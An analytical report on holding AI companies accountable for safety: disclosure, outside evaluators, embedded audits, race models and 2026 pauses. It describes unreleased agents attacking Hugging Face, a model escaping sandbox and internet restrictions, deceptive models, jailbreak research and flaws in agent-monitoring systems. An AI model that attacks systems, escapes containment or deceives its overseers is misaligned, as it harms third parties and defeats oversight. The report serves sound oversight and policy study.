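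Delaying publication is another option. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the maker privately and sets a deadline for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. This gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so quickly.

This is harder with AI models. A jailbreak may affect several companies at once, and fixing it thoroughly may require more training. Nobody can fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. There may also be too many flaws to deal with one at a time. AI Frontiers describes research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested. Universal jailbreaks work on a wide range of harmful requests.

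When a training method improves both safety and sales, a company can also protect its lead by delaying publication. It could use the method in its next model and publish it a few months later. That seems a reasonable compromise for most methods. But if a method prevents a serious danger, six months is a long time, since competitors might release several models without it. Companies can voluntarily agree on publication deadlines, but only government can compel a company to publish a method it wants to keep secret.

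The third possibility is for a company to file a full report in confidence with a public body and publish a shorter one. Companies already give CAISI some information voluntarily, but they can't be sure it will stay private. US freedom of information law exempts trade secrets, but companies may not know in advance how an agency or a court will apply the exemption to a safety report. Congress could settle this, and making filing compulsory would also require a law. Mint reports that Sam Altman supports a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government.

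Confidential filing doesn't have to discourage companies from admitting mistakes. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI authority could offer similar protection for near misses while still investigating serious harm. It could also publish totals, such as how many serious flaws companies reported and how long they took to fix them, without revealing any particular flaw.

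## What academics and outside evaluators can check

A company that files a confidential report decides what goes into it, so someone else has to check it against the model and the company's records. University researchers and a few specialist non-profits want to do this, but how much they can check depends mostly on what the company lets them see.

### What academics bring and what they lack

Academics can find flaws that companies missed, sometimes without being invited to look. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched automatically for jailbreaks on open-weight models, and some of those jailbreaks also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Other researchers could repeat the experiment because the method and the open-weight models were public.

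Peer review adds another check, since other specialists look for mistakes before a journal or conference accepts a paper. But it usually takes months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Reviewers also can't check evidence that a company won't let the authors share.

A professor can publish bad news about an AI company without losing a job there, but some professors also have roles at these companies. For example, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

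Universities can't afford to build models like those they want to study. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies produced 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Academics can experiment on smaller models, but some dangerous abilities may appear only in larger ones.

Outside researchers also lack legal protection. Terms of use commonly forbid jailbreaking, which a safety test may require. Companies can close the accounts of researchers who break these terms, or sue them. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether the generator reproduced scenes from films.

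In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by companies not to punish researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Many speakers at a workshop that October, organised by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, also wanted such protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting only auditors who follow established good practice, which would make it harder for a criminal to pass off an attack as research. Companies could offer much of this protection by changing their terms of use, but they can't stop a prosecutor from applying computer crime law, so complete protection requires legislation.

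### Four levels of access

| Access | A claim that an evaluator could check | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | "Our chatbot refuses to help make biological weapons" | Unreleased models |
| Access before release | "We haven't missed a dangerous ability in our next model" | What the company does with the result |
| Internal records | "The incident happened the way we described it" | Records the company didn't hand over |
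| A permanent place inside the company | "We follow our own safety rules" | Anything the company keeps off limits |

At the first two levels, a test can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it always works. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings that evaluators tested. Testing before release is much more useful than testing afterwards, because the company can still delay the model. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its release decisions.

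An evaluator with access to internal records can find out what a model did when no customer was using it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that audits should cover a company's security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. Six months later, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At Level 1, which was best practice when they wrote, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can vouch mainly for particular systems. Level 2 requires more private information and looks at the whole company. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the leading developers. At Level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they think Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet,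 so even an evaluator working inside the company would have to take some things on trust.

Several authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. It is therefore more convincing when they admit that the most reliable audits don't exist yet.

### Who pays the evaluators?

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to support independent research at universities, research institutes and startups. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors: Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Researchers apply through calls for proposals on subjects such as biological and cyber risks. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the Fund at first, with an advisory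 committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The Forum took over in 2025.

Companies help choose which questions the Fund supports, and a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to be tactful. However, these arrangements don't show that the Fund rejects critical proposals.

Company money was common in universities before the Fund existed. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up 135 professors working on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding history they could determine, 48 (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies. The study covered four prestigious departments and didn't test whether the money changed anybody's findings, but it does show that working at a university is weak evidence of financial independence.

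The same problem affects professional evaluators. Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), so Anthropic's own $1 billion for evaluation isn't simply a fee to Accenture. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but it could lose sales if its report put businesses off using Claude. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

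METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment for this work. It still depends on AI companies' goodwill, because they can choose not to invite it back.

### The Hugging Face incident

The news that OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face's systems came out in stages in July and August 2026:

- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible.
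- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praises its help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- 28 July: OpenAI (2026) adds that the unreleased model involved was an internal prototype, which it has since deactivated.
- 29 July: METR and Redwood Research agree terms with OpenAI for an outside investigation.
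- 26 August: OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI later said that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but only for models they have put on the market, and the main model in this incident never was. However, about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, so it may be unclear whether the requirement applied.

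For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) see about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a large set of the messages the agents had exchanged. Two of the three work for METR, and the third is Redwood's chief scientist. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

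OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigators could not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

The evaluators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, for a total of six days, and they significantly revised their report both times. This reflects well on OpenAI, which could have left them with the first version.

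Three people couldn't read nearly all the material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Analysing this one incident used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, which OpenAI provided. That is up to 4% of the AI Safety Fund's initial money. Few university departments could do such work without a company's help.

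OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work but could redact any other private information. It also suggested changes, and they edited some of the report's emphasis and tone in response. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they had marked. The marked redactions included some background on how the company trained and used the main model.

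The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) explains that the investigation revealed that roughly 700 agents, rather than one or two, took part in the attack. OpenAI might have published this anyway, but readers would have had only the company's own account to rely on.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major developers and wants outsiders to lead or review future investigations of the worst ones. It wants them to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, neither of which OpenAI's terms had allowed.

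### What happened to the September pledges

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise. These "embedded evaluators" would work inside each company, where they could watch training, follow decisions and talk to staff.

Anthropic had gone further by December. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Accenture's AI business Faculty and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio have less access. SecureBio is reviewing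 one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will do this work.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results it produces.
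- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This is a substantial programme, but it isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes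 the choice of evaluators and thinks their work is valuable, but also concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and no law requires either company to host them. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement when the pilot ended, and the pilots last only six weeks or four months.

In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees afraid to answer evaluators' questions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must also involve the company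 before any substantive conversation.

### May they publish?

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

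Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't let Anthropic veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they covered. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI says that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

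The right to disclose a refusal matters because evaluators haven't always had it. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

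### Checking without a right of access

An invited evaluator can still publish a finding that is awkward for the company. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was doing this work. The work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

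METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but other researchers can't judge them or properly review METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence. They have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

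Voluntary access therefore works fairly well for finding danger at a company that wants outsiders to look, but much less well for questions the company would rather avoid. METR and Redwood weren't allowed to ask whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is still only an allegation, but the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce the relevant records. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also have a legal right to see a developer's records. If a company refuses to show something to an invited evaluator, the evaluator can at most tell the public, and only if its contract allows that.

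## Whether companies keep safety promises under competition

An outside evaluator can tell the public that a company has broken a safety promise, but the company may still be better off than if it had kept the promise. That depends on how much it gains from breaking it and how long its rivals take to notice.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. In each period, two firms choose to be careful or fast, and their choices bring these payoffs:

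| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Firm A is fast | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If two firms compete for only one period, each does better by being fast whatever the other does, so each gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3 if both had been careful. Firms that compete for years can do better if each promises to be careful as long as the other is, and to be fast forever once it discovers that the other has cheated.

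Whether this threat works depends on d, the weight a firm places on the next period. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Suppose it takes k periods to discover cheating. A careful firm earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheat earns 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Being careful is at least as good if:

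d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If firms detect cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.50 for an agreement to hold. If detection takes four periods, d must be at least 0.84. So two firms with d = 0.7 could keep an agreement that they check every period, but not one that they check every fourth period.

If an outside rival takes customers from the two firms when they are careful, and this cuts their reward for joint care from 3 to 2, the threshold rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 for k = 1 and to 0.93 for k = 4.

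A penalty can work even in a single round. If a fast firm pays a fine F with probability p, cheating on a careful rival is worth 5 − pF on average, so being careful is at least as good when pF is 2 or more. A fine of 20 and a one-in-ten chance of being caught would be enough. Neither firm would have to trust the other or think about the future. Either a regulator or a court enforcing a contract between the firms could impose the fine.

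### What two models of the race add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a similar situation without numbers. All three worked at OpenAI. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that several companies are competing to stay ahead. They mostly treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this and use it as a worst case. If one company spends less on safety, it moves ahead, and its rivals cut their own safety spending to keep up. The companies end up in about the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

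Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs in the example:

- Everyone gains a lot when all are careful (the 3).
- Everyone loses a lot when all are fast (the 1).
- A cheat gains little extra (the 5).
- A company that is careful alone loses little (the 0).

The fifth is trust. The 0 doesn't appear in the formula above because the formula describes firms that already have an agreement, but it would matter a great deal to a firm deciding whether to go first.

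They also ask why drug companies, which want to reach the market quickly too, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. In the example, this is like playing with the penalty already in place.

Very rapid progress makes cooperation harder because developers then face something closer to a single round of competition than a long series, which weakens the threat of retaliation against a company that breaks its promises. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer. If he is right, that threat is getting weaker as the danger grows.

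The assumption that being first brings an advantage is questionable, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Followers can learn from the leader's research or distil its models. A company that would lose little by coming second has less to fear from a pause.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

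If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With two teams (n = 2), µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know everyone's capabilities. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to about 67%. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes big risks when its rival is close.

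This result bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. On its own, publishing could show rivals how close they are and encourage them to hurry. But Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include agreements, and they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Publishing is therefore more likely to help if it leads to an agreement.

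The single finish line also makes the model more pessimistic than it needs to be. If companies have to win the lead in AI again every few months, coming second once is only a temporary setback.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies signed in September. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and help people identify AI-generated content. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

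The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so a company that was slightly behind could release a new model they didn't cover. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which mostly closed this loophole for the second group of companies.

The study turned each commitment into a rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

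A company may protect its weights well but not disclose how, since details could help a thief. The low scores may therefore exaggerate the problem. But a company could name the security standard it meets without revealing much, and Anthropic, one of the first seven signatories, later delayed a model partly because it wanted better protection for its weights. Scores also varied widely even though all these companies were under competitive pressure, so competition can't be the only reason some disclosed much less than others.

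The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen developers, including Chinese and Middle Eastern companies, promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February, and a few more joined later. Each company would state in its framework what level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

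METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. xAI had published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency, which the company denied.

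Most signatories produced the documents they had promised, though some were late. It is much harder to find out whether they kept the promise to stop. Each company sets its own risk threshold and decides whether its model is below it, so it can avoid breaking its promise by being optimistic about the risk.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, such as how they assess risks and whether they protect whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company scored above a D on planning for the control of AI systems much more capable than people.

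Companies can fairly object that the Institute campaigns for slower AI development and chooses what the experts grade. The Index also doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises. A developer that never promised anything can get a D, while one that breaks an ambitious promise may still score better than its rivals. The Index is more useful for comparing companies' preparations than for learning what they do when caution costs them money.

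### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Other developers wrote similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on them.

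Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and an appendix of commitments concerning competitors.

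Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would fall behind in safety research too. Anthropic also argued that a single company may be unable, without government help, to provide some of the safeguards future models will need, such as protection against theft by foreign governments.

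In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view of the move away from "hard commitments". He expected it to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, so the old promise was less binding than people thought.

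Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause is most valuable when a company is under pressure to break it. Anthropic isn't known to have paused under the old promise, and gave competition as a reason for removing it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promises Anthropic and others made in Seoul, which had no exception for companies with close rivals.

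The two-firm example gives Anthropic some support. A firm that promises to be careful whatever happens gives its rival no reason to be careful, because the rival can collect 5 in every period. Only a conditional promise gives the rival something to lose. But the rival must be able to tell when the condition holds, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, makes a related complaint about an Anthropic pledge from June 2026, which applied only if every rival slowed down too. The post calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because, it argues, one of those rivals would never slow down.

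Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this quickly, but it makes any particular version hard for competitors to rely on.

Some states now require developers to publish safety frameworks. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own policy. Companies have a clear reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legal document, because regulators could penalise them for breaking those promises. The state can then enforce the promises in the compliance framework, but the company can change those in its own policy whenever it likes.

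### Costly restraint in 2026

If companies always put competition first, they wouldn't have held back as much as they did that year.

| When | What the company did | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release | Concern about misuse |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
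| August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
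| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

Some of this restraint weakened the companies' competitive position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos, according to Tech Trenches. Both statements come from companies that like to appear responsible, but withholding a leading model for four months very likely did some competitive harm.

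Safety incidents are the best explanation for the pauses in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also connects the slowdown to security and alignment problems. OpenAI had practical reasons to stop, because agents that a company can't contain during training may attack a customer or supplier, or damage the company's own systems.

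The effect of public pressure is difficult to separate from that of the incidents. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have dealt with it quietly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September former researchers' warnings had gone viral and employees had resigned. A pause that month reassured employees as well as the public, and losing its best researchers may set a developer back more than stopping training for two weeks.

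Siddiqui also reports that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Training uses the same kind of chips as serving customers, so OpenAI might have given up less by pausing in September than it would have when it had chips to spare. This doesn't show that the safety reasons were false, and nobody has reported that the shortage caused the pause.

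OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will keep a safety standard without an accident forcing it to. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and the company gave up a planned release. However, the FTC was already investigating the leading laboratories, Congress was discussing AI bills, and a model that was good at lying could have caused another scandal. No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, but fear of the law may well have influenced the decision.

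There is little evidence that an agreement caused any of these decisions. OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which suggests it did not agree on the pauses with them. The timing of most of the pauses also fits each company's own problems.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. This delay is harder to explain, because he said no security incident had prompted it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment".

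UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving model capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January. But smaller experiments continued, so the company would lose less than six weeks of progress.

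Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. It can use the model for alignment, security and safety research during that time. This exemption makes sense, but safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a method for getting a model to follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness.

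Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing and two more models on 9 November, then listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which also makes a six-week delay look small.

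Still, the delay probably happened. In October, Anthropic had listed it among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. A law written to protect shareholders therefore made a voluntary safety claim easier to believe. But the law didn't force Anthropic to delay, and the disclosure doesn't show whether the time was well spent.

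Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus.

These pauses don't fit the one-round version of the two-firm example, in which a firm that is careful alone gets nothing. They fit the model by Armstrong and colleagues better, because in that model a leader that knows it is well ahead can be more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of most other developers. Their pauses lasted between a couple of weeks and four months, while Anthropic estimated its lead with Mythos at several months. Anthropic's revised policy follows the same logic. If this explanation is right, companies will show much less restraint when the race is close, or when they need a year to make a model safe and have a lead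 of only two months.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's first essay

Companies that can't slow down alone because of competition might be able to do so together. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was an early attempt at this, but the employees who signed it couldn't commit their companies to anything, and the letter didn't set a speed or a date.

OpenAI made its own appeal on 9 September, which Axios covered under the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Siddiqui reported that by 11 September Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult.

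Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out the next day. His first reason for slowing down was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't present a calculation behind this forecast.

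He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers of later models by studying them. Researchers now have much more to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on how companies use the time, because they will be no safer if they spend it preparing a larger training run.

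Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. He thought the steps could overlap, and he didn't want a complete halt to training. In the two-firm example, evaluators would reduce k, the time needed to discover cheating. The second step may conflict with antitrust law.

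Because legislation is slow, an Anthropic co-founder wanted companies to set voluntary standards while governments worked on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. If they did, customers would wait longer for products, but the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face and worried Amodei would keep improving.

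### Who would enforce a slowdown?

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a common limit on AI's abilities, an idea Jakub Pachocki had already suggested. Developers could raise the limit in stages as safety methods improved, but before each stage a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones.

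Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They also gave governments no specific role. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. A company could therefore exceed the limit for a long time before its rivals could prove it.

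Amodei called for a law in his second essay, published a few hours before OpenAI's statement. According to Diario TI, the law would let public agencies or licensed private testers block a model's training or deployment. It would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common measure.

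thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further, and companies that comply with a federal law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The main reason to prefer Amodei's proposal is that it would be legally enforceable. But a legal duty may achieve little if a company can satisfy it with paperwork alone. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that Meta, xAI or Anthropic itself couldn't easily game. He also thinks that tests and audits need to have consequences, and that Amodei should explain how to ensure they do.

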